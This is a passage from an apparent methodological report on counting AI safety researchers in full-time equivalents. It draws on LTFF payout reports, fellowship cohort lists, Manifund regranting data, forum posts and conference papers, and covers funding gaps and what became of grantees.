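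The OECD continues to count employees who are on holiday, sick leave or parental leave. A grantee who takes three weeks off between grants should be counted too, so the analyst can treat a gap of up to a month as leave. In a longer gap, only the weeks spent on research should count, not those spent applying for jobs.

A grantee funded to upskill for six months may begin with textbooks and end with an original experiment. The research starts with the experiment, but a funder's one-line description of the grant is unlikely to include that date. If the grantee can't supply it either, the analyst should give that person's research time as a range from zero to six months.

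## Finding people in grant records, programme lists and author lists

To apply the hours rule, an analyst needs each person's name, the start date and duration of their research, and their time fraction, meaning the share of a full working week they spend on it. No public source includes all four. Grant records usually include a name and a duration, programme lists include names, and posts and papers include names and a date by which the work was finished. The analyst has to combine these sources and mark which facts are guesses.

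### Turning grant entries into rows

LTFF published its grants in a database and in payout reports. Two of the reports cover more than half the grants it ever made. The first, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covers the 16 months from January 2022, and the second, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), covers the next 11 months.

A typical entry lists the grantee, the amount, the month of the award and the purpose. Grantees usually wrote the purpose line when they applied, so it describes planned work. Any duration is given in the same line. An automated copy of the database on Longterm Wiki (2026) has a separate field for the grant period, but it is empty for Carson Ezell, whose description mentions a three-month part-time stipend. The copy also dates the grant to April 2023, whereas the payout report has July. Where the two differ, the fund's own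 report is safer.

Here are ten entries from Zhang and colleagues, turned into rows of data:

| Grantee and amount | Person | Earliest start | Duration | Time fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Udell, $80,000 | Udell | December 2023 | 1 year | Full-time |
| Ross Nordby, $40,000 | Nordby | September 2023 | 1 year | Part-time, hours unknown |
| Aidan Ewart, $7,929 | Ewart | October 2023 | 6 months | Part-time, hours unknown |
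| Aidan Ewart, $23,159 | Ewart | March 2024 | 4 months | Not stated |
| Bilal Chughtai, $48,084 | Chughtai | August 2023 | 6 months | Not stated |
| Bilal Chughtai, $42,460 | Chughtai | October 2023 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Avery Griffin, $32,000 | Griffin | May 2023 | 4 months | Not stated |
| Lucius Bushnaq, $32,002 | Bushnaq | May 2023 | 4 months | Not stated |
| Thomas Kwa, $14,880 | Kwa | Before October 2023 | Not stated | Not stated |
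| AI Safety Support, $50,000 | Jay Bailey | June 2023 | 6 months | Not stated |

Only Udell's row is nearly complete, and its start date is a guess because LTFF recorded award dates rather than start dates. Kwa's grant, for example, paid for a study he had already done. Other grantees had to wait for their money. The earlier report lists Jeffrey Ladish's $98,000 as approved but unpaid, and the later one lists it as a July 2023 grant to his organisation, Palisade Research. An analyst who merged the two reports without checking would count it twice.

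For most entries, it is reasonable to count the grant period from the month after the award, then check how much the result changes with a three-month delay. The delay does not change the annual total for a six-month grant awarded in February, but it moves much of an autumn grant into the following year.

Chughtai received two grants two months apart, the first for six months. He can't have worked full-time on both at once, so the second probably covered the period after the first. At the first grant's rate of about $8,000 a month, the second would have lasted a little over five months. The later report gives no duration for at least ten of its named research grants. One of these is Logan Smith's $40,000 grant, but according to the fund's longer write-up, he was receiving that amount every six months.

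How much of their time grantees spent on the work is the hardest fact to find. Of the 122 entries in the later report's main table, six describe the work as part-time and only Udell's describes it as full-time. LTFF generally expected grantees to work full-time, so that is the natural default for the rest, but it may not always hold. Roman Leventov received $6,669 for six months, so he had either very low living costs or another income, and if he had another income, he may not have been working full-time on the grant.

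Some grants add money without adding research time. In 2021 LTFF gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). Later that year it gave him another $17,355 because he was short of money (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). This topped up the first grant, so the two together still paid for about one person-year.

### How many grantees have no name

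EA Funds made public reports optional for the people it supported, and told applicants that opting out would "very rarely affect" an individual's chance of a grant. Linchuan Zhang, the later report's main author, suspected that some people asked for anonymity just because a public funding source can be annoying.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
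| Amount paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grantees who asked for no public report | 52 | 13 |
| Entries marked "Anonymous" | About 70 | 25 |
| Share of grants without a name | About 37% | 27% |

More than 16% of the grants covered by the earlier report appear to be hidden. The 16% counts only the 52 grantees who Bergal and colleagues say wanted no public report. The list of grants for the period also has about 70 anonymous entries, and these appear to be different people. The list has roughly 260 entries in all, so adding the 52 accounts for all but about a dozen of the 327 grants. The anonymous entries also add up to about $2.1 million, whereas the 52 received $1.41 million.

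The later report is clearer, and its counts can be reconciled exactly. Smith's $40,000 appears both among the highlighted grants and in the table. If that is a single grant, the report has 128 entries, and the 13 missing ones bring the total to 141. The text puts the anonymous share at about 10%, but 25 out of 141 is 18%. The dollar figures fit less well, since Zhang and colleagues total the anonymous grants at $790,251, while the amounts listed beside them come to just over $1 million. The number of grants is therefore a better guide than the dollar amounts to how much is hidden.

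An anonymous entry can still add to a count of person-years, but including it in a headcount is risky because the same person may appear by name in another source. One entry from 2021 is for a "6-month salary to do AI alignment research", which is half a person-year if the grantee worked full-time. About eight of the 25 anonymous entries in the later report are for technical alignment research. The others include grants for biosecurity, policy work and conference travel.

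The 13 unlisted grants total $529,819, an average of about $41,000 each. Nothing else is known about them, so some could have gone to organisations or to work on another subject.

LTFF also referred some applications to private donors, including two in late 2021, two in the next period and at least two in the period after that. One of them, John Wentworth's $50,000 for six months of research, is still listed in the 2021 report. Private donors had no obligation to publish anything, so others may not appear in any public record.

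Counting approvals as grants can overstate the number of people funded. In the later period LTFF accepted 159 applications and paid 141 grants, and in late 2021 three grantees withdrew after approval. When a source lists approvals and payments separately, an analyst should count only the payments.

### Entries that cover several people

A grant can support a team. Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos shared $167,480 for six months of work on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Counting them as one grantee would miss three people and, if all four worked full-time, one and a half person-years. That entry lists all four names, but the entry for a $115,411 grant to a team led by Alexander Turner lists only Turner, though the grant included payments to five team members.

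Griffin's and Bushnaq's entries could instead cause an overcount. Both have the same description, a four-month stipend "for two people", which would mean four researchers if read literally. Much more likely, Griffin and Bushnaq were the two people and each received one stipend, which is how they appear in the table above.

Grant records leave out more people when the money goes to an organisation. In June 2022 LTFF gave $316,000 to MATS, then called SERI MATS, without listing the fellows. In March 2024 it gave $103,822 for a year of PIBBSS, covering a summer fellowship, an affiliate programme and a reading group. For such grants, the analyst should drop the grant from the count and look for the programme's own list of participants, since keeping both would count the same people twice.

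Some organisations in the data are a single researcher with a company or charity handling the money, so deleting every organisation would leave out people who should be counted. A $50,000 grant to AI Safety Support paid for Jay Bailey to work on one interpretability project, and a $43,159 grant to Prompt Human Inc. funded Quentin Feuillade-Montixi for six months. Other grants went through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a project with no legal status of its own. For example, Ashgro is listed as the recipient of money for both Apart Research and the research group Timaeus, although neither team works for Ashgro in the ordinary sense.

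The purpose line usually shows who is behind an organisation, so finding these people requires reading it. It won't identify everyone, because EA Funds was generally willing to leave individuals out of an organisation's public report if they asked.

### Cohort lists

Fellowships often publish the names of their participants. For example, ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people with their project titles and short biographies, but not their dates or weekly hours. The programme's own page gives the dates, so each fellow can be recorded as one row covering ten weeks from 6 July. This assumes that everyone on the list started on time and finished.

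The list has seven fellows in the technical AI safety track, eight in technical governance and nine in AI governance. Counting only the first track would leave out some alignment researchers. In technical governance, Zoe Tzifa-Kratira was testing whether models reveal hidden goals written into their instructions, and Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni was studying how misalignment builds up in systems of several AI agents. Including both raises the count from seven to nine, so the project titles are worth reading.

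The biographies are the best evidence for spotting duplicates. Jazon Szabo had already completed fellowships at LASR Labs and MATS. Cath Ge-Wang, an Oxford undergraduate, was working with two researchers at UK AISI, had previously worked with the non-profit Redwood Research and was due to work at MIRI next. The dates are missing, but if several such positions fell within one year, the same person could appear in three or four sources.

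Cohort lists rarely show who stayed on. Most MATS fellows now continue into an extension, but an analyst with only the original list can't tell which ones and has to apply the programme's average rate. For earlier years, LTFF's records include some of the names. In March and April 2024, the fund made at least six grants explicitly for MATS extensions, including one of Ewart's. Anyone who uses both the average rate and the individual grants will count those months twice.

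### Manifund's regranting data

Manifund is a funding platform on which experts, called regrantors, each decide how to give away a budget. By June 2026 they had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the date, regrantor, project and amount for each of the 146 grants in the cycle from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. It doesn't list the grantee or the duration, so the analyst has to open each project's page to find them.

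The title occasionally helps, as with "3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect", which includes both a duration and a time fraction. (Inspect is a tool for testing AI models.) But that project has two rows, because Marius Hobbhahn gave it $10,000 in August 2025 and $10,000 in September, so adding up the rows would count three months of work as six. Another project, "Fund thebes' model tinkering", has three rows from two regrantors. The rows therefore need to be merged by project before looking for people.

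Other grant titles don't show whether the recipient was funded to do research. A $38,000 grant titled "General Career Support" could have funded half a year of research or job applications.

Regranted money is also only part of some projects' budgets. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the Alignment Forum, raised $238,000, of which $135,000 came from regrantors. Dividing the regranted amount by a typical stipend would therefore underestimate how long some people could work. The index covers only the regranting programme, so it would miss researchers funded by ordinary donors on the platform.

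Much of the money went to established groups, or to projects that don't belong in a count of researchers, such as a feature film and a project on organ donation. In June 2026 Ryan Kidd gave $4,000 to AI Safety Roster, which aims to be "a searchable directory of everyone in AI safety" and may eventually make finding researchers easier.

### Forum posts

The Alignment Forum is the main public source for people who have no funder. Each post shows its author and the date the work ended, but not how long the work took. After filtering out employees, as McAleese did, the analyst looks up the remaining authors in the grant records and cohort lists.

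Matching a grant record with published work can turn a name into a usable entry in the count. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Nicky Pochinkov $71,695 in October 2023 for 12 months of independent research, with the results to be posted on LessWrong. The grant shows that he planned the research and his posts show that he did some work, so together they support an entry of about one person-year.

Pseudonyms are less of a problem here than in most sources because some grantees use the same pseudonym everywhere. One "anonymous" LTFF grantee of 2021 appears as Gurkenglas, a name an analyst can look for among the forum's authors.

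If an author has no matching grant or fellowship, the analyst either asks the author for the duration and time fraction or leaves them blank. In McAleese's data, more than half of his "Other" group appeared to have posted only once in six months, so assuming full-time work would be a serious mistake.

### Papers and their acknowledgements

Papers give authors' full names and usually their affiliations on the first page, where an author without an employer may write "independent". A paper's date is even less useful than a forum post's, since a conference can accept a paper many months after the research, when the author may already have a job. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers LTFF had supported to work on sparse autoencoders. A paper published after such a move could list only the new employer.

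A study published in 2026 shows that acknowledgements reveal few grantees, even though authors often thank whoever paid for the work. The researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and found 2,328 on AI safety. (NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place.) They then searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and used the model again to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

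Only 10 of the papers credited LTFF, compared with 120 for Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

LTFF paid 468 grants between January 2022 and March 2024 alone. Even if each of the 10 papers came from a different one of those grants, acknowledgements would lead back to about 2% of them. Many of the other grants paid for study, travel or events, and much of the research went into blog posts, workshop papers and preprints, which the study didn't cover. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to rewrite their research for academic readers, and as far as Zhang knew, neither of the resulting preprints had been formally published when LTFF reported on the grant. The search also missed some credits because it covered only the first part of the acknowledgements. The researchers estimated that it overlooked around 10% of links to organisations,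 far too few to change the 2% figure much.

Fellows are easier to trace in this way. The study named MATS as the main organisation behind 48 papers, more than any other, partly because the study treated a fellowship as the host even when only the acknowledgements mentioned it. But when a paper has several authors, the acknowledgements may not make clear which of them was the fellow.

The conferences also cover some subjects much more than others. Of the safety papers, 657 were on interpretability and 27, or about 1%, were on agent foundations. Author lists are therefore likely to omit conceptual researchers who work alone, and are more useful for adding a few names than for estimating the size of a group.

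### People on none of these lists

None of these sources includes a researcher who lives on savings and hasn't published anything, someone with a private donor and no public report, or a volunteer whose team gave up before finishing its paper. Of the three people in the running example, the grantee would be in a funder's records unless they had opted out, and the fellow would be on a cohort list if MATS published one. The engineer might appear only as one of several authors on a paper, if there was one. Combining the sources can't find the people missing from all of them, but the overlap between the sources can help to estimate how many there are.

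Part-time and unpaid researchers are more likely to be missing than full-time grantees. Adding more funders' records would make the list longer without making it more representative.

LTFF's closure in August 2026 makes the problem worse, because it ends the field's longest public series of small grants to individuals. Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, will keep listing public grants in the same database. EA Funds also plans quarterly reports with totals by subject and grant size, the first due before the end of 2026. These totals will include private grants, which the database omits. This could improve on LTFF's 13 unexplained grants, because an analyst might at least learn how many private grants were for technical research.

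The two series still won't form one consistent record. The new fund favours organisations and supports biosecurity work only if it involves AI. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) planned to make some of its last grants through Lightcone Commons, so one researcher could appear in two or three sets of records for the same months. Another could disappear from the EA Funds database in autumn 2026 while continuing the same work with another funder's money. For 2026, an analyst needs to match names across all these funders' records before drawing conclusions from a fall in the number of LTFF grantees.

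| Source | Name | Start date | Duration | Time fraction | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF payout reports | For about 63% to 73% of grants | Month of award only | Usually, in the description | Rarely | Private grants, unnamed team members, participants in funded programmes |
| Cohort lists | Yes | On the programme's page | On the programme's page | On the programme's page, if at all | Extensions, early departures |
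| Manifund regranting index | On the project's page | Date of grant only | Sometimes, in the title | Rarely | Other donors' money; one project can fill several rows |
| Alignment Forum | Name or pseudonym | No, only date of post | No | No | People who don't post; employees need removing |
| Conference papers | Yes | No, only date of publication | No | No | Blog posts, preprints and workshop papers; most conceptual work |
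| Acknowledgements | Funder, but often not which author it paid | No | No | No | Nearly all LTFF grantees |

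## Converting short and part-time work into full-time equivalents

A list of researchers with dates and hours becomes an annual total through one formula:

annual FTE = the sum, over all people, of (months worked in the year ÷ 12) × (share of a full working week) × (share of that time spent on research)

The total of 0.80 person-years for the grantee, the fellow and the engineer assumed that all three spent every working hour on research, but real grants often cover other activities too. For example, a six-month grantee might spend the first two months studying, and someone who works half-time all year might spend a fifth of those hours running a reading group for beginners.

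| | Months ÷ 12 | Share of a full week | Share on research | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantee, six months | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fellow, 12 weeks | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Half-time researcher, all year | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Together | | | | 0.96 |

These people add up to slightly less than one full-time researcher. Without adjusting for the share of their time spent on research, the total would be 1.23, which is 28% too high.

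Small errors matter when an analyst repeats them for hundreds of people. Rounding a 12-week fellowship from 2.8 months up to three overstates each fellow's time by 8%. Someone who reports doing "half-time research" may have already left out time spent in a reading group, so multiplying by 0.8 to exclude it would subtract it twice.

### What 130 camp participants add up to

AISC is a good test of the formula because many people each do a little. If 130 participants work ten hours a week for three months, they supply

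130 × 3/12 × 10/40 ≈ 8 FTE.

The edition with 130 participants was AISC9, in 2024, when AI Safety Camp asked applicants to set aside at least five hours a week, though some projects required more time. It had asked for ten hours in 2023 and does so again in *11th edition*, its page for 2026 applicants. The 2024 teams worked from 15 January to 28 April, or 15 weeks rather than 13. Five hours a week for 15 weeks brings the total down to 4.7 FTE.

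The headcount also needs checking. AI Safety Camp reported 130 participants on 26 projects early in the edition. Its *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* later gave 159. Research leads probably explain most of the difference, since 26 projects would have at least 26 leads, and Holton and Yagudin, who assessed the camp for Arb Research at the organisers' request, describe the 130 as participants other than research leads.

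Judging by their titles, seven of the 29 projects the camp advertised for 2024 weren't alignment research. Examples include restricting AI companies through the courts and organising an online conference. If the teams were of similar size, about 121 of the 159 participants worked on technical or conceptual alignment.

Five hours was a minimum, so the true figure may be higher. The post *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on interviews with participants and mentors from earlier editions, puts a project at about a hundred hours of work. If that is per person, it comes to nearly seven hours a week over 15 weeks.

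| Assumptions for AISC9 | People | Hours a week | Weeks | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 130 | 10 | 13 | 8.1 |
| Actual dates, minimum hours | 130 | 5 | 15 | 4.7 |
| Final headcount | 159 | 5 | 15 | 5.7 |
| Alignment projects only | 121 | 5 | 15 | 4.4 |
| Alignment projects, a hundred hours each | 121 | 6.7 | 15 | 5.8 |

A fair estimate for AISC9 is therefore 4 to 6 FTE. The estimate for a camp of 130 in 2026 would be about 8 FTE, before removing projects on other subjects.

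The change in hours also makes the camp's headcounts hard to compare between years. The minimum commitment was 75 hours per participant in 2024 and 140 in 2026. At those minimums, the 159 people in AISC9, the 2024 camp and the largest up to then, did as much work as 85 people would in 2026.

### How the inputs go wrong

When a grant or fellowship runs past the end of a calendar year, the analyst has to divide its months between the two years. Nicky Pochinkov's 12-month stipend, for example, dates from October 2023. If he started in November, 0.17 of a person-year belongs to 2023 and 0.83 to 2024. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to the *Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker*, an online listing of programmes. A full-time fellow there adds 0.30 of a person-year to 2026 and 0.10 to 2027. For MATS's summer 2026 cohort, with six-month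 extensions for three-quarters of the fellows, about 58 of the 73 person-years fall in 2026 and 15 in 2027.

Assigning all of a grant's work to its award date causes errors that roughly cancel if the funder makes grants at a steady pace, because work left over from last year's grants offsets the work on this year's grants that will be done next year. The errors don't cancel when the pace changes. LTFF paid about 20 grants a month between January 2022 and April 2023, then about 13 a month over the next 11 months, so this method would make the estimated number of researchers fall sooner than the actual number did.

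The months covered by a retroactive grant, such as Thomas Kwa's, count toward the period when the grantee did the study. Other grants end early. Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024), the forum edition of the fund's payout report, describes nine months of support for Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree. He graduated three months ahead of schedule and didn't need all the money.

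A no-cost extension gives a grantee more time without more money, and its effect on the person-year count depends on why the work is late. For example, a six-month grant might end up lasting nine months. If the grantee fell ill or took on other work, the total research may still be half a person-year, but an analyst who changes the duration to nine months and still counts the grantee as full-time would record 0.75. If the grantee worked full-time throughout and lived on less each month, 0.75 is correct. The original grant entry doesn't show which case applies, so the analyst has to ask the grantee or give a range.

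A programme's stated hours are usually what it asks of participants, not a measurement of what they work. Estimates based on stated hours will be too high if participants drop out or do less than they promised, and too low if they do more than asked or if teams continue after the programme ends, as AISC encourages them to.

Hours may also vary from week to week. MARS, a part-time mentorship programme, began its 2025 edition with an intensive week in Cambridge. Participants then volunteered about eight hours a week from home until April. If the week in Cambridge was full-time, each person worked roughly 120 to 150 hours in total. Counting only eight hours for that first week would leave out 32 hours per person.

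A fellow who works 60 hours a week for 12 weeks does 0.35 person-years of work if unpaid overtime is included, and 0.23 if it is not. The lower figure is better here because counts of staff at AI companies and non-profits also leave out overtime, so including it only for fellows would exaggerate their share of the field. The OECD's limit of one FTE per person suits this count for the same reason. Part-timers' extra hours should be included, however. An AISC participant who works 15 hours a week instead of ten should count as 0.375 FTE rather than 0.25 during the camp.

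The share of a grantee's time spent on research usually has to be judged from one sentence. LTFF gave Benjamin Sturgeon $12,000 for four months of "independent research and AIS [AI safety] field building in South Africa", but the entry doesn't show how he divided his time. His research could amount to anywhere from 0 to 0.33 person-years, and assuming an even split gives 0.17. This assumption is acceptable for one person among many, since some of these guesses will be too high and others too low. It is a poor one for a large group with the same purpose, such as everyone with an upskilling grant, because the errors would all be in the same direction.

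Errors in the inputs multiply. If the estimate of hours is twice the true figure and the estimate of the research share is a quarter too high, the result is 2.5 times the true figure. The analyst should therefore spend the most effort on the hours of large part-time programmes and the least on whether a grant began in May or June.

### Counting every part-timer as half

In a comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese said he would count each part-time employee of Epoch, a research organisation, as roughly half a full-time one, to avoid underestimating their output. Half is a sensible guess for people with part-time contracts whose hours are unknown. It works much less well for the programmes that supply most of the part-time alignment researchers whose hours are known.

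| Group | Hours a week | Actual share | Effect of counting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow with a part-time exception | 20 | 0.50 | None |
| AISC participant, 2026 | 10 | 0.25 | Twice too high |
| MARS participant, after the first week | 8 | 0.20 | 2.5 times too high |
| AISC participant, 2024 | 5 | 0.125 | 4 times too high |
| SPAR participant | 5 to 20 | 0.125 to 0.50 | Up to 4 times too high |

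Part-time grantees are closer to half of a full-time equivalent. Zhang's list doesn't give hours for any of its six part-time entries, but their pay allows a rough estimate. Holton and Yagudin estimated from LTFF's database that a year of a funded researcher's time costs about $80,000. At that rate, Ross Nordby's $40,000 for a year would pay for half his time, Carson Ezell's $8,673 for three months would pay for 43%, and Aidan Ewart's $7,929 for six months would pay for only 20%. At the rate of Ewart's next grant, which was $23,159 for four months, his part-time grant would pay for 23%.

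The average across all six grants is about a third of full-time. One grant was for biosecurity and two were for AI governance, so this average is useful for checking the shortcut, not for estimating the hours of alignment researchers. Pay is also a weak guide to hours, since a student may accept a low rate. Still, a third for part-time grantees and a quarter for volunteers would be better defaults than half for everyone.

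The shortcut also adjusts only for weekly hours, not for duration. Counting each of AISC9's 130 participants as half a researcher, without adjusting for the camp's 15-week length, would give 65 FTE, almost 14 times the figure based on the camp's minimum hours.

### From grants per year to people at work

Funders report how many grants they make in a year. To find out how many people are at work at any time, an analyst also needs to know how long the grants last:

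average number active = number starting per year × average duration in years

If 100 people a year start six-month grants, an average of 100 × 0.5 = 50 are active. Each grant supplies half a person-year whenever it begins, so the average holds even if the starts are unevenly spaced. This relation is known as Little's law in queueing theory.

If nobody gets a second grant, the headcount for the same year is three times as large, at 150, because 50 people are already at work on 1 January and another 100 start during the year. If everyone renews once, the 100 grants a year go to 50 new people who each stay for a year. There are still 50 people at work at any time, but the headcount falls to 100. Renewals like Logan Smith's therefore affect the headcount much more than the amount of work.

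The average duration has to include the long grants. If 80 of the 100 grants last four months and 20 last a year, the average is 5.6 months, and about 47 people are active at a time. The one-year grantees are a fifth of those who start but 43% of those at work on a typical day. A survey of current grantees will therefore over-represent long grants, and an average duration calculated from it will be too high.

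Six months is close to the average length of the LTFF grants for this work. Excluding grants that mention part-time work, Zhang lists 38 named grants that state a duration and pay mainly for one person to do technical alignment research. They average 5.4 months and range from one month to a year.

The relation describes a steady state, so it is unreliable just after a funder speeds up or stops its grantmaking. If a funder makes six-month grants at an even pace and then closes, half its grantees will still be working three months later. LTFF's closure in August 2026 should therefore lower a count of active researchers only gradually, especially since the fund still had $2.8 million to give out.

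Fellows start together in cohorts rather than in an even flow. The table below adds MATS's summer 2026 cohort, but not its other cohorts, to the 50 grantees. It assumes that three-quarters of the fellows begin a full-time, six-month extension as soon as the main programme ends.

| Date in 2026 | Grantees | MATS summer cohort | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 August | 50 | 120 | 170 |
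| 20 September | 50 | 90, all on extensions | 140 |
| Average over the year | 50 | 58 | 108 |

A snapshot in August gives more than three times as many people as one in May, and none of the dates gives a figure near the average. The September figure also depends on the source. MATS's summer programme had ended three weeks before that snapshot and its autumn cohort had not started, so an analyst using cohort lists would find no fellows and report 50 people instead of 140.

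The date also affects which programmes appear. By 20 September, ERA's fellowship had been over for nine days, Astra's fellows were in their first week, and Anthropic's were halfway through a programme that the *Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker* lists as ending on 20 November. A September snapshot would therefore make the field look more concentrated in company-run and longer fellowships than it was over the summer.

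If only snapshots are available, averaging several improves the estimate. In this example, twelve snapshots, one on the first day of each month, would average 100, compared with a true figure of 108.

### Checking the total against the money

An analyst can check a count of grantees by dividing the money spent by the cost of a researcher-year. Arb's figure of $80,000 per researcher-year matches Logan Smith's annual rate, so it again gives about 440 person-years for LTFF's $35 million, or nearly 50 a year. A count of 150 LTFF-funded researchers working in an average year would need a very good explanation.

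Holton and Yagudin call their cost figure a rough calculation, but it closely matches the 38 research grants from Zhang's list, which have a median rate of exactly $80,000 a year. The rates run from about $13,000 for Roman Leventov to $200,000 for John Wentworth. The mean, weighted by duration, is about $89,000. The mean is the right figure here because total spending equals the mean cost times the number of person-years, and using it lowers the result to about 395. Wentworth's grant accounts for most of the gap between the mean and the median, since without it the mean is $82,000.

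The number of grants provides a separate check. If each of LTFF's roughly 820 grants had paid for 5.4 months of full-time research, together they would have funded about 370 person-years. This is close to the estimate based on money, but it doesn't confirm that LTFF funded that much research, because both calculations treat every grant as a research stipend.

Many of the grants weren't simply salaries for researchers. Zhang's list includes $115,000 for a master's degree, $140,000 for someone to coordinate rationality meetups and $275,000 for a research platform, including computing and contractors. Zhang and colleagues also report that Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for the AI safety community, received $99,330 to pay for 1.25 FTEs for a year, of which $66,000 was for stipends. Dividing the whole grant by $80,000 gives 1.24, almost exactly the number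 of staff it funded, but their job was to build and maintain websites, so the grant adds nothing to a count of researchers.

The 38 research grants account for 28% of the money LTFF paid out in the 11 months they cover. Adding technical research grants that are anonymous, part-time or without a stated duration raises the share to roughly 38%. If that share held for the fund's whole history, LTFF would have paid for about 150 person-years of technical alignment research (16 a year) instead of 440.

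This estimate leaves out money that reached researchers through organisations and grants that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) never listed, but the share was probably lower in the early years. In its closing announcement, LTFF described its remit as broadly longtermist, meaning it could support many kinds of work to benefit future generations, and said it had focused mostly on AI risk only in the last few years.

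The work was also spread unevenly over the nine years, so the average of 50 people is a poor guide to any particular year. At $80,000 per person-year, LTFF's spending would have supported about 114 people at a time between January 2022 and April 2023, 73 over the following 11 months, and about 30 during the rest of the fund's history.

The 440 is a ceiling only if $80,000 is the right cost. A lower cost per year means more person-years for the same money:

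| Cost per person-year | Basis | Person-years from $35 million |
|---|---|---|
| $89,000 | Mean of 38 LTFF research grants | 395 |
| $80,000 | Arb's figure for a funded researcher | 440 |
| $60,000 | Arb's figure for a junior independent researcher | 580 |
| $53,000 | Arb's figure for upskilling grants | 660 |

Costs may have been lower in some years. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) first set Adam Shimi's pay at $60,000 for the year, though a later top-up brought it close to Arb's figure. If $60,000 had been typical and 38% of the money went to research, the fund would have paid for about 220 person-years of research rather than 150. The $53,000 figure is less useful here because it is the average annual rate for grants that involve upskilling, so using it raises the count by including many people who were mainly studying. If LTFF had spent half its money on upskilling, it would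 have supported about 550 person-years in total, but only about 220 of research.

The same figures need to be checked before they are used for 2026. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year, and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate of pay, a budget the size of LTFF's would support 175 person-years before computing costs.

Spending is a particularly bad measure of work that is almost unpaid. Artem Karpov received $1,739 for six months of study and research, including work on an AISC project. At $80,000 a year, that would pay for about eight days. For its 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp sought $230,000 for participants' stipends and related costs. At the same salary, that would pay for 2.9 person-years, but 150 participants would supply about 10. If the camp paid no stipends, this method would count their work as zero.

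## How many keep working after a grant or fellowship ends

After a grant's last payment, the grantee may carry on the research unpaid while waiting for more money, look for a job, join an alignment organisation or leave the field. These outcomes affect a count differently, but a funder's records look the same in every case.

### Gaps between grants

Funders can take much longer than usual to decide. LTFF's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. By the middle of 2023 the fund was short of money, and it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its funding bar. Some applicants didn't know this. One who had applied at the end of April was still waiting four months later, despite having sent two emails, which LTFF apologised for missing.

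Renewals also became harder to get. LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022 and calculated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. Someone whose first grant was among that 28% could reapply with an equally good proposal and be rejected.

One funder's delay can also hold up others. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran out of money while waiting for LTFF's decision and closed. A donor who could have paid for a year of its work had held back, assuming that LTFF's silence meant the fund had concerns. A few days after announcing the closure, the organisation's head learned that LTFF had delayed because it was low on funds. By then the head was burnt out and didn't want to fundraise again.

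Some people avoid grants altogether because of this uncertainty. In MATS's 2024 survey, one alumnus who had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me". Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

Funding gaps may differ in length under the successors to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Lightcone Commons has three months between rounds, so a grantee who applies only when the money runs out would wait an average of six weeks for the next round, plus the evaluators' review time. LTFF expects the Transformative AI Fund to make decisions on a rolling basis, so applicants there wouldn't have to wait for a round to open.

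Suppose every grantee alternates between six months on a grant and three months without one. On any date, for every 50 people on grants, another 25 are between grants. A count of current grantees misses a third of the work if all 25 continue their research full-time, and none of it if all 25 are applying for jobs instead.

An analyst can often tell a gap from a departure by waiting. If a grantee's name appears within a year in another grant record, a cohort list or a forum post, the interval was probably a gap, and the analyst can ask the person how much they worked during it. If the name never reappears, the person may have left. This doesn't help much with a count for 2026, because someone whose grant ended in September has had only a few months to reappear. The analyst could assume that people will return at the same rate as in earlier years, but LTFF was open then, so that rate may not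 apply.

### What became of LTFF's grantees

The most detailed public review of LTFF's early grants is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere looked at 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after the fund made them, and briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Share of money |
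|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 13% | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with unknown outcomes had also done so, the share would be 74%. Sempere left out another five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and counting those as unknown too widens the range to 39–79%.

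These are success rates for projects and can't be used as retention rates for people. One successful grant paid Robert Miles to make videos about alignment, and another supported a community centre in Moscow. A researcher can also leave the field after a successful project, or fail at one project and spend years on the next.

Sempere's review shows that removing people from a count as soon as their public output stops will remove some who are still working. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no visible output had failed, but after contacting some of them, learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

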